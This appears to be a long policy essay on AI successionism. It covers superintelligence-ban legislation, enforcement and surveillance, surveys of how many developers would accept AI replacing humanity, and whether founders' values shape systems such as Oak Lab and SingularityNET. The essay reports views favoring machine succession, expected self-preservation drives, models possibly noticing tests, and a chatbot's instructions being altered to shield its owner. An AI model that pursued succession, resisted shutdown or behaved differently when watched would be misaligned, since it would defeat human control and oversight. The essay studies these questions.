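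This answer is fair for superintelligence itself, where a cautious developer can stay well clear of the boundary, but much weaker for precursor traits that ordinary products may already have. People should not have to guess whether they could go to prison for 20 years over their software. Congress could fix much of this problem by setting a minimum level for each trait, letting the new department publish tests, and reserving prison for people who ignore a warning. These changes would narrow the law without exempting any developer because of its size.

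Other critics object to the scale of the ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of several years might be necessary and that the United States needs an AI agency, but he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and Aguirre would add that tools can cure diseases without being able to run the world. But nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain if researchers had to keep their tools below human level in at least one respect. That uncertainty supports Marcus's preference for a temporary ban that legislators would have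 to reconsider. They could extend it, though it could also end too early.

### Surveillance

To illustrate how much policing a vulnerable world might need, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and human officers would check anything suspicious. He does not propose this as a policy for today, and he recognizes that a government could use the same system to crush its opponents.

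A tyranny with enough power to enforce rules on every developer might be as hard to reverse as an AI takeover. The case for universal rules therefore has to account for the risk that the enforcers become tyrants, and a small reduction in the danger from hobbyists would not justify that risk.

MIRI and Aguirre have a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of specialized hardware. A handful of companies make the chips, so governments could trace most of them from the factory to the data center. Aguirre compares the security features he wants in AI chips to those in modern phones. Officials would learn a great deal about data centers without learning much about anyone's private life. The rules would hardly affect people who run small models at home.

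The reply fails if a dangerous system can run on ordinary computers. Inspectors would then have to watch programmers instead of chips, and the monitoring would start to resemble Bostrom's panopticon. Toner's warning that a given AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time applies here too. Universal rules are easiest to defend while small projects can do little harm, but they become most oppressive once those projects are dangerous enough to need them. The best hope of avoiding this is to slow the discovery and spread of cheap methods, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research. But those restrictions also limit what people may study and publish, including work that would make AI safer.

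### Enforcement

Without an international agreement, a determined founder could escape an American law by moving to a country with no ban, and a small lab is much easier to move than a large one. Casar has acknowledged complaints, some from the tech industry, about a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls. However, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes the technology as a race that America has to win.

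The threat of prison would do little to deter the apocalyptic residual, which weakens the case for a universal law if they are the main reason for it. But such people rarely work entirely alone. They need investors, colleagues and landlords, and often a company that will rent them chips, and most of those people do not want to go to prison. The ban on funding a forbidden system would make it harder to raise money for one, and an employee who might have kept quiet about a legal experiment would have a reason to report a crime. The law would also let officials stop a project before it hurt anyone, which ordinary liability does not. Many developers who would legally risk humanity's future would not break the law to do it, because they think of themselves as scientists or entrepreneurs and want others to keep treating them that way. A solitary programmer with a cheap method and enough savings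 could still evade the law, and no proposal short of Bostrom's panopticon would reliably find him.

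## How common successionist views are among people who build AI

No published survey of AI researchers or poll of the general public appears to have asked directly whether people would accept or prefer AI replacing humanity. But researchers have surveyed thousands of people in the AI field about related subjects, such as the chance of human extinction, and several journalists have described successionists they met. This evidence suggests that only a minority of AI developers hold successionist views, though it does not show whether that minority is closer to 1% or 10%.

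How common successionist views are among project leaders matters for the oversight of small developers. If 1 percent of leaders held these views, the 53 smaller AGI projects in the 2020 inventory would probably have had at most one successionist leader. If 10 percent did, we should expect about five.

### Forecasts of extinction

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that studies experts' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median probability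 for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

Human extinction was the question's example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent who would welcome extinction had no way to say so. Such a person could also have answered honestly without revealing that view, because the question was about effects on humanity, and someone can believe that extinction would be terrible for humanity but good for the universe.

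Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the questions' framing as alarmist. If the criticism is right, researchers may think extinction is less likely than their answers indicate, but we still wouldn't know how many of them would object to it.

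Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring a preference when they asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Sixteen percent chose "much faster", 23 percent "somewhat faster", 27 percent the current speed, 30 percent "somewhat slower" and 5 percent "much slower". Verdon would presumably choose "much faster", but so would someone who just hopes AI will cure cancer. Faggella might prefer a slower pace, to allow time to build a worthy successor. The 16 percent is therefore neither an estimate of the share of successionists nor an upper limit on it.

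Some other answers are weak evidence against widespread indifference to humanity's fate. Seventy percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54 percent of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Someone who thinks machines should go their own way has less reason to care about this problem, but a successionist might still support safety research to make sure the successor is a good one.

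### What researchers worry about

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3 percent mentioned existential risk, 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, and 1 percent mentioned a loss of human agency or meaning. The most common worry was malicious use at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent.

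The other 97 percent would not necessarily be content to see humanity replaced. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already doing harm. The 1.4 percent who said that nothing worried them are not obviously successionists either. One of them wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software", which is almost the opposite of thinking that AI deserves to replace humanity.

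The open question gave successionists a chance to say they feared humans would hold AI back. The published categories include worries that only about one answer in a thousand mentioned, but none is a fear that humans will stay in charge. One percent of answers concerned a stall or pause in AI progress, but Karanam's example is about development getting stuck and doesn't mention who should rule. This is modest evidence that few researchers hold successionist views strongly enough to volunteer them. More might agree with such views if asked directly, and people often keep quiet about opinions their colleagues would find repugnant.

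In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind these worries in a much smaller sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Forty-three percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, although 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. Fifty-seven percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Some arguments for succession rely on that belief, but it is also a common reason for wanting to treat machines kindly while humans stay in charge.

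Field also asked when we should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Again, a person could choose the last answer because they want AGI to help people.

The responses fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner and to think we can always turn off a misbehaving system. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent were more cautious and expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. A successionist might fit neither cluster, because they would probably think of future AIs as a new species and still want them soon. Searching the data for that combination would not reveal much, because the sample is so small. If 5 percent of the respondents were successionists, there would be only five or six of them. Nine out of ten people Field contacted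 did not reply, and we don't know how their opinions would have changed the results.

### Attitudes to conscious machines

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the public the same questions, so their survey is the most useful for comparing the two. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives the world and feels things such as pleasure and pain. The median estimate of the probability that an AI system would have it by 2100 was 70 percent among researchers and 60 percent among the public.

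The two groups differed more about whether anyone should build such a system. Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to do so, while 17 percent of the researchers agreed and 59 percent disagreed. People can create a conscious machine without giving up their place to it, so this gap doesn't show that researchers are more willing to be replaced. Forty-six percent of the researchers also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and a quarter disagreed.

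Their answers about rights are more informative. Dreksler and colleagues asked what an AI system should be entitled to if people were confident that it had subjective experience. Both the researchers and the public gave the least support to autonomy, to civil and political rights such as voting, and to "computing rights" such as access to energy and self-development. Thirty-five percent of the researchers supported computing rights, compared with 49 percent of the public. If AI researchers generally wanted machines to take over, we would expect them to support these rights more than the public does. The averages could still include a small group of enthusiasts, and someone could oppose rights for the first conscious machines while wanting a much better machine to take over later.

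These are also the closest thing to a baseline for public opinion. They suggest that Americans are warier than AI researchers of creating conscious machines, but they do not show how many Americans would accept being replaced by such machines.

### Three people the surveys would confuse

The three researchers in the following table are imaginary. Ana fears AI will end humanity. Ben thinks nobody will build AGI for centuries. Clara thinks AI will replace humanity and would be glad if it did.

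| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI ends humanity this century | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Biggest worry about AI | Extinction | Misinformation | Regulation |
| Best speed for AI progress | Much slower | Much faster | Much faster |
| Would accept replacement by AI | No | No | Yes |

We could not tell Ana from Clara by their forecasts alone, or Ben from Clara by only the speed they want. Their biggest worries differ, but many people who worry about bad regulation have no interest in succession.

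Combining the answers would not solve the problem either, since someone might expect a substantial risk of extinction, dread it, and still want to move fast. The journalist Jasmine Sun has met many such people during long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading AI companies. In a conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Sun says they are motivated by a mixture of optimism about what AI will do for humanity, a belief that nobody can stop it, and a wish to secure their own future before it arrives. A researcher with any of these motives could give the same survey answers as a successionist, so survey teams need to ask directly whether respondents would accept the replacement of humanity.

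### What people in the field report

No direct survey exists, so most claims about how common successionism is come from people who have heard others defend it. Faggella brought many of its defenders together at the Worthy Successor symposia he held in San Francisco and New York in 2025. Sigal Samuel of Vox attended the invitation-only New York event, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

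Afterwards, over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive. The researcher said he was "okay with it" "on the cosmic level" because companies had trained AIs on human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. If Samuel's account is accurate, someone at one of the companies with the means to build very powerful AI accepts succession even if humans go extinct.

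The symposium shows that such people exist, but we can't tell from the guest list how many there are, because the organizer invited people who might be interested in the subject. Some guests did not share the view. Carson came to argue against it, and Samuel came to write about it. Others wanted to merge with machines or extend their own lives, which is closer to transhumanism. If Faggella was right about the room, most people everywhere else agree with Carson.

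Samuel nevertheless writes that successionism is "not a fringe view". Samuel's reasons are about influence. Besides the guests' employers, Samuel mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. These gestures show sympathy for the movement, but they don't show that either man would accept the end of humanity, so neither should be called a successionist because of them.

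In a 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, David A. Price called being untroubled by machine succession "a niche position in the AI world" that "includes influential believers", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He named the people who hold this position "Cheerful Apocalyptics". One of them, Sutton, told Price that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he thought it would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

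Sutton's answer goes further than his earlier remarks, because Price asked about machines that choose to destroy us. But he was describing what he could accept under a demanding condition, and he did not say he hoped for it. He also speaks openly, so the headline of Landymore's article about Price's essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, overstates the case. Landymore also points out that Sutton does not make decisions at a big technology company or design its models.

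Price's essay adds a second account of Larry Page's opinions. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". If Tegmark remembers the word "desirable" correctly, Page favored digital life rather than merely tolerating it. Tegmark's account makes it less likely that Musk invented the whole story, although it is still secondhand.

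Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft and often criticizes Silicon Valley, how common the idea was. Lanier said that AI researchers regularly discuss it at dinners and parties, and that some complain that people who have children become too committed to the human species. He thought only a "small" number believe humans should get out of the way, but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Both can be true, because people often enjoy discussing shocking ideas they don't believe.

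Sun's impression is similar. At one workshop, a man told Sun that while everyone else was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, he was more worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would be "still running the show". Another influential person was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. The first man preferred that machines take control, while the second person seemed not to care much either way. Neither called for human extinction in the words Sun quotes. Sun does not think such views are "the majority belief or common belief within the AI labs".

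Price, Lanier and Sun all suggest that successionists are few, and Samuel's article does not really contradict them, because a small group can be influential. However, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lanier's estimate comes from Price's essay, which Slashdot and Landymore only relay, so these count as roughly one source. All of these observers also move among well-connected people at conferences, parties and large companies, so they would be unlikely to meet a programmer trying to build AGI alone in Ankara or Perth. The 2020 inventory of AGI projects does not fill this gap, since its five projects with transhumanist goals were not necessarily successionist.

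### The figure of 5 to 10 percent

People who discuss AI risk online sometimes say that 5 to 10 percent of AI developers would find it acceptable for AGI to replace humanity. One reader gave this figure without a source in the comments on *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay itself contains no estimate of how many people hold the view.

The closest estimate with a stated basis comes from an AI safety researcher, who wrote in an online essay that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 percent, seem okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. The researcher based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom said that humanity probably does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. It is unclear whether the commenter's figure is related to this one.

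An estimate of 1 to 10 percent is very wide. If the researcher had spoken to 300 people, it would mean anywhere from 3 to 30 successionists. Counting the answers of a random sample of 300 would have given a narrower range. For example, if 15 had endorsed replacement, the estimate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

But the colleagues were not a random sample. A researcher known for worrying about extinction will attract people with strong opinions about it, including some who want to argue. Nobody asked them all the same question, either. A remark that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may express a considered wish for succession or passing despair at the news. Some colleagues who held the view may also have kept it to themselves, which would make it seem less common than it was.

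The estimate is credible evidence that successionists exist and are not extremely rare in one researcher's circle, but it does not justify the claim that at least 5 percent of AI developers are successionists. A policymaker who needs a working assumption would do better to consider how a proposed rule would perform if 1 percent of developers held this view and if 10 percent did than to pick a number in between.

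### Questions that would measure succession directly

A better survey would have to separate the four degrees of commitment. It might ask:

- **Predicting:** How likely is it that AI systems will replace humanity by 2100, so that few or no humans are alive?
- **Accepting:** Suppose that this happened. Would the outcome be acceptable to you?
- **Preferring:** Would you choose this future over one in which humans flourish and remain in charge?
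- **Pursuing:** Do you intend any of your work to help bring this future about?

The second question is too vague, because people's answers will depend on how the replacement happens. In his essay, for example, Alexander imagines a future he would call "basically fine", in which AIs with hopes, art and philosophy settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, but he thinks it would be a catastrophe if an unconscious machine killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force, and he doesn't think AIs he would accept will appear by default. His answer to a vague question could make him look like a successionist, even though he wrote the essay partly to warn successionists that they were taking too much for granted.

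The survey team could therefore write four descriptions of the replacement and assign one to each respondent at random. The descriptions would differ in whether people choose to have fewer children until none are left or the AIs take over by force, and in whether the AIs are certainly conscious or nobody knows. If 20 percent of those who read about a voluntary handover to conscious machines accepted it, but only 1 percent of those who read about a violent takeover by machines that might not be conscious did, no single figure would show how common successionism is. For most purposes, a regulator should worry more about the people who accepted the violent takeover.

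Randomly varying the wording would also show how much the answers depended on it. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, their respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the year was 2116. Opinions about succession could easily be as unstable, since many people will never have thought carefully about it.

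A survey needs separate questions about futures in which AIs govern while humans live comfortably, and futures in which people upload their minds or merge with machines. Otherwise some respondents will count these as replacement and others will not. Asking the public the same questions, as Dreksler and colleagues did with their own questions, would show whether AI developers' views are unusual.

### How a list experiment works

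Many successionists know that most people find their view repugnant, and some would deny holding it even in an anonymous survey. Social scientists study such opinions with list experiments. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive one.

Suppose that 3,000 authors of AI conference papers take part, and that a computer assigns half of them at random to a control group. The control group sees four ordinary statements:

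1. Universities need more computing power for AI research.
2. Conferences should accept fewer papers.
3. Most published AI results are easy to reproduce.
4. Companies should publish the parameters of all their models.

The other 1,500 people, the treatment group, see the same four statements and a fifth: "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, even if no humans were left." Because assignment is random, the two groups should agree with the first four statements about equally often, so any difference in their averages should come from the fifth.

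Suppose the control group reports 3,000 agreements in total, an average of 2.00 per person, and the treatment group reports 3,090, an average of 2.06. The estimated share of people who accept replacement is the difference:

2.06 − 2.00 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

This estimate has a wide margin of error because answers to the ordinary statements vary from person to person. If the standard deviation in each group is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7²/1,500 + 0.7²/1,500), or about 0.026. The 95 percent confidence interval is 6 percent plus or minus 5 points, or 1 to 11 percent. This survey, though larger than the one from AI Impacts, would therefore barely improve on the existing guess of 1 to 10 percent.

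To reduce the margin to 2 points, the team would need almost 19,000 respondents. A cheaper improvement is to give everyone two lists. Half the sample would see the sensitive statement on the first list and the other half on the second, so each half would serve as the control group for the other. If answers to the two lists were unrelated, averaging the two estimates would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points without any more respondents. The team could also make the totals vary less by choosing ordinary statements so that people who agree with one tend to reject another. This would also make it less likely that someone agrees with all five statements and reveals their opinion by answering "five".

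Careless respondents are a bigger problem when an opinion is rare. Suppose 5 percent of people pick a number at random. Their answers would average 2 on a list of four statements (0 to 4) and 2.5 on a list of five (0 to 5). This would raise the estimate by 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, even if there were no successionists. The team can remove this error by adding a fifth statement to the control list that nobody could honestly agree with, such as "I have walked on the Moon."

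The control group could then answer the direct question as well. If 3 percent of them admitted to accepting replacement and the list experiment gave 6 percent, with a margin of 5 points, the difference could easily be chance and wouldn't establish that half of all successionists conceal their view. The list experiment is worth running mainly because it could detect widespread concealment, for instance if 3 percent admitted the view and the list estimate was 15 percent.

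### Reaching the small projects

Even an excellent survey of conference authors could miss the developers whom a size threshold would exempt, because some small AGI projects publish no papers and their founders may have worked in another field. To reach them, the survey team would need to compile its own list of projects, as the GCRI researchers did but in more languages, and invite the leader of each one.

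With so few people, a list experiment would be too imprecise to be useful. If 72 leaders took part, 36 in each group, the margin of error would be about 32 percentage points under the same assumptions as before. The team would instead have to ask direct questions in confidential interviews, preferably through a university with no ties to any regulator, and publish only totals.

A low response rate would then be a serious problem. Suppose half of the 72 leaders agreed to an interview and none of them accepted succession. Even if that half were chosen at random, there could still be four successionists among the other 36, since a random half would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. In practice, the selection would not be random. A founder who suspected that the answers might lead to new rules would have a good reason to decline or lie, and the incentive would be strongest for the few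 who were actively working toward succession. The interviewers could compare the answers with the founders' talks, essays and interviews from before anyone proposed to regulate them, when they had less reason to be careful.

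## Whether founders' values shape the systems they build

If interviews with the leaders of small AGI projects found three or four who would accept machine succession, a regulator would need to know whether that opinion affects what they build. An engineer's religion rarely affects the strength of a bridge, but an engineer who did not mind whether the bridge fell down might inspect it less carefully.

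### Four routes from belief to product

A founder's values could affect a system through the choice of research goal, the technical design, the safety work and the terms of release.

Hoping to see minds greater than ours may lead a programmer to work on AGI instead of, say, translation software. But people who want AGI to cure diseases also work on it, so the choice is weak evidence of a developer's view on succession.

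Inspectors would also find it hard to infer founders' values from a system's technical design, because founders with different motives could write the same code. One founder might build an agent that sets its own objectives because they believe a successor should be independent, and another because they expect such an agent to learn faster.

Successionism should matter most in decisions about safety and release, which depend much less than other decisions on a founder's scientific opinions. Safety work includes testing an agent for dangerous behavior, limiting its access to other computers and making sure people can switch it off. This work takes time and money, and a founder who would accept a loss of human control has less reason to spend them. The terms of release cover who may use or copy the system and whether anyone can withdraw it later.

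A founder's successionism explains a decision only if another founder with the same scientific opinions, but who wanted humans to stay in charge, would have decided differently. It is not enough for the decision to be consistent with successionism.

### What founders leave behind in their companies

The best general evidence on founders' influence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s to June 2001. Its researchers chose firms at most ten years old with at least ten employees. They asked a founder of each firm what organizational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

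The researchers classified the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. Five combinations were common. In a "commitment" firm, for instance, the founder hired people who fitted the culture, hoped a sense of belonging would keep them there, and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line. In an "autocracy", people worked for money under direct supervision.

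*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an early analysis of 100 firms, found that the founder's model helped to predict which personnel policies a firm later adopted, when it adopted them and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared the founder's model with the chief executive's in 156 firms and found that the two fell into the same category in 94.

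That figure needs some care because in 48 of the 94 firms, both answers fell into a residual category for people who fitted none of the five models. Among the 86 firms whose founder held one of the five, 46 had a chief executive who held the same one. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect only about 14 matches. Founders' ideas therefore lasted much more often than chance would explain, but they did not last in nearly half of these firms.

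Some of this persistence probably comes from founders staying in charge. The model had changed in 42 of the 60 firms that had appointed an outsider as chief executive, but in only 33 of the other 96. But Hannan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that suggests founders' choices can last after they are no longer in charge. The founder's original model predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not.

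Changing the model also roughly tripled a firm's risk of failure, while appointing an outsider without changing the model had no clear effect. *Labor Pains*, another paper from the project, offers a partial explanation. It found that more employees left after a firm changed its model, especially the most senior ones. People who joined because they liked the founder's way of doing things may resist a new one.

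However, the researchers studied how firms treat employees, which is very different from what an AI system does. Hannan and colleagues note that companies regularly change their products without losing their identity. Founders also cannot simply decide what a learning system will value, the way they can decide how to hire people. The sample excluded firms with fewer than ten employees, so it left out companies the size of many small AGI projects. A founder may have even more influence in a three-person company, since nobody else has much authority, but the Stanford data cannot confirm this.

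### Do language models reflect their makers' outlook?

Researchers have looked more directly for makers' opinions in AI systems, though only in large language models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This avoids asking a model for its politics, which tends to produce unstable answers.

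The models' attitudes varied with the region where their developers worked. Western models, for example, were relatively favorable to figures associated with human rights and minority groups, and Russian models to figures associated with Russia or the Soviet Union. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, differed from the other models when prompted in French or Spanish. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to progressive figures than Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

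Buyl and colleagues found a contrast between Gemini and Grok, but they also found that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok. If founders' personal politics determined the results, we would not expect Musk's and Altman's models to be so similar, because the two men have been on opposite sides of a bitter lawsuit. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they train their models.

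The text available for training may also shape the views a model expresses. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The study links this to state control of the media. A government can thus influence a model even if its developers do not share that government's views.

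In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models speak more favorably of the companies that made them, which is a narrower kind of influence. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favorable each answer was. Their statistical method accounted for differences in how favorable the models are in general and how damaging the stories are.

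The bias scale runs from 0, where a model treats its maker like any other company, to 1, where it is as favorable as possible to its maker and as unfavorable as possible to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias.

The company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by using documents written by loyal employees. Or a model that knows who made it might have developed the tendency without anyone encouraging it. Finke and Casper could not tell which explanation was right. At the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased, but newer models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested.

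Not all models from these four companies show the bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to AGI coming from language models when a post about the subject is tagged with their own maker's name. Two of OpenAI's models gave the same probability either way, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the post was tagged with Google's name.

A company's reputation also differs from its founder's philosophy. Grok comes closest to showing a founder's personal influence. According to Finke and Casper, xAI's head of engineering said that someone had changed Grok's instructions to make it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of the news stories in their experiment describes Grok looking up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. A few lines of instructions can evidently make a product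 favor its founder's interests, at least until someone notices.

None of these studies measured models' answers about machine succession, and their results would not easily apply to Oak Lab. A language model can absorb opinions from its training text, the people who rate its answers and its instructions. Sutton wants an agent that starts with as little human knowledge as possible. If he succeeds, his opinions could influence the agent in fewer ways, mainly through the reward, the signal used to score its performance.

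### Oak Lab and Keen Technologies

Sutton's stated view that people should not resist succession seems to fit Oak Lab's plans to build agents that never stop learning, set some of their own goals and run on very little power. But Sutton and Javed give scientific or practical reasons for all three features, and people who have never endorsed succession want similar systems.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed base their argument for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. Sutton explains that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. No agent can learn everything in advance, so it has to rely on approximations and adjust them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who can no longer walk because they have lost their sense of where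 their limbs are. Some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

A developer who wanted obedient assistants would also have reason to want continual learning, since an assistant must learn what its owner likes. The coding company Cursor already updates one of its models from users' behavior, although in large batches. Sutton's commitment to learning from experience is also older than his known remarks about succession. He says he was "just doubling down on what I was always thinking" when he moved to Alberta in 2003.

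The agents' own goals come from a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", which Sutton described in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The agent first picks out features of its experience, such as the sound a toy makes. It sets itself the problem of producing a feature and learns an option that does so. It then learns what usually happens when it uses that option, so it can plan in larger steps than single movements. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and finding out what each can do.

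Such an agent sets these smaller problems in pursuit of a reward that it does not choose, so it would be misleading to say that it chooses its own purpose. Sutton's reason for the design is that programmers cannot know in advance which concepts an agent will need. Someone who firmly opposed succession could accept that argument and build the same agent, though they might worry more about it. Designers who did not write the smaller goals may be unable to list them, and some could conflict with what people want.

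The 20-watt target also has an ordinary explanation, since anyone who pays for electricity or wants to put an agent in a robot would like to reach it. Javed told Sequoia Capital that it is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He and Sutton expect better hardware to close much of the gap within five to ten years. Sutton calculates that computers improve about a hundredfold in a decade, so an agent that could run on 2,000 watts today could run on 20 by then. Reaching 20 watts could also help a developer avoid compute thresholds, but neither founder gives that as a reason.

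Sutton's science and his successionism may have a common source. He told Sequoia Capital that it is "hubristic" to emphasize how people differ from other animals, and that the difference is one of degree. Someone who sees nothing very special about human minds may find it easier both to build a mind without human knowledge and to accept that it could replace us. If so, successionist opinions might help predict which founders will favor such designs. But talking Sutton out of successionism would not change his designs, because his scientific arguments for them do not depend on it.

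Sutton's opinions could make more difference to Oak Lab's safety work, about which he and Javed have said little. When an interviewer suggested that humans would become irrelevant if everything went right, Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and said the world would become more interesting for them. The interviewers did not ask how the lab would test or restrain its agents, and neither founder brought it up. Sutton did say he wants a mind that stays coherent and does not drift "off into crazy land", but he was talking about keeping its knowledge correct, and an agent with perfectly coherent knowledge could still harm people. The founders' silence about testing and restraints is weak evidence of neglect, since the lab is very new and investors' podcasts are a poor place to look for safety plans.

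At Keen Technologies, where both men worked before, Sutton agreed on much of the technical program with John Carmack, who is not on record as a successionist in accounts of their partnership. In Amii's announcement, Sutton said that they had "a common view of what is needed to understand and create an artificial mind". Carmack founded the company in 2022, and it had five people when Sutton joined the following year. According to Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*, Carmack loosely aimed to have a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by about 2030.

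The comparison is imperfect because Carmack also said that Sutton's work had been formative to his own education in AI. He may have adopted Sutton's methods without his philosophy, which would at least show that the two can be separated. Sutton again gave a technical reason when he left. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes him saying that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in learning from experience but considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Neither the partnership announcement nor Snyder's article discusses safety, so we can't use them to compare the two companies on the issue where a successionist founder would most likely differ.

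### SingularityNET and Softmax

Goertzel's SingularityNET is a test case for whether founders' values shape systems through how they are released, because it aims to spread AI services across a decentralized network. If many people run parts of a system on their own computers, there may be nobody whom a government or a worried founder can order to switch it off. Publishing the code has a similar effect.

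Fitzgerald and colleagues report that SingularityNET's openness is meant to democratize code and make AGI research accessible to anyone. Two other projects in the 2020 inventory, MARAGI and DeepBrainz, gave much the same reason, and neither had a transhumanist goal. Plenty of programmers who have no opinion about posthuman life also prefer open code. Some successionists might welcome a system that people could not shut down, and Goertzel could want that as well as wide access, but a statement in favor of wide access is not evidence that he does. For a regulator who has to stop a dangerous system, Goertzel's intention would matter less than whether anyone could still stop it.

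Release terms are a poor guide to values in general. Big Mother, Drayker and Cyc all shared their code only on request, but Big Mother and Drayker hoped to build a community of collaborators, while Cyc wanted to attract customers.

Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, now runs an AI company called Softmax. He appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode titled *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*. As the title suggests, Shear pictures AGI as a new kind of cell that joins the tissue of intelligent life. Faggella describes him as one of the few public technology leaders who seem to take both building and aligning AGI seriously. The two also discussed what people might owe to digital minds.

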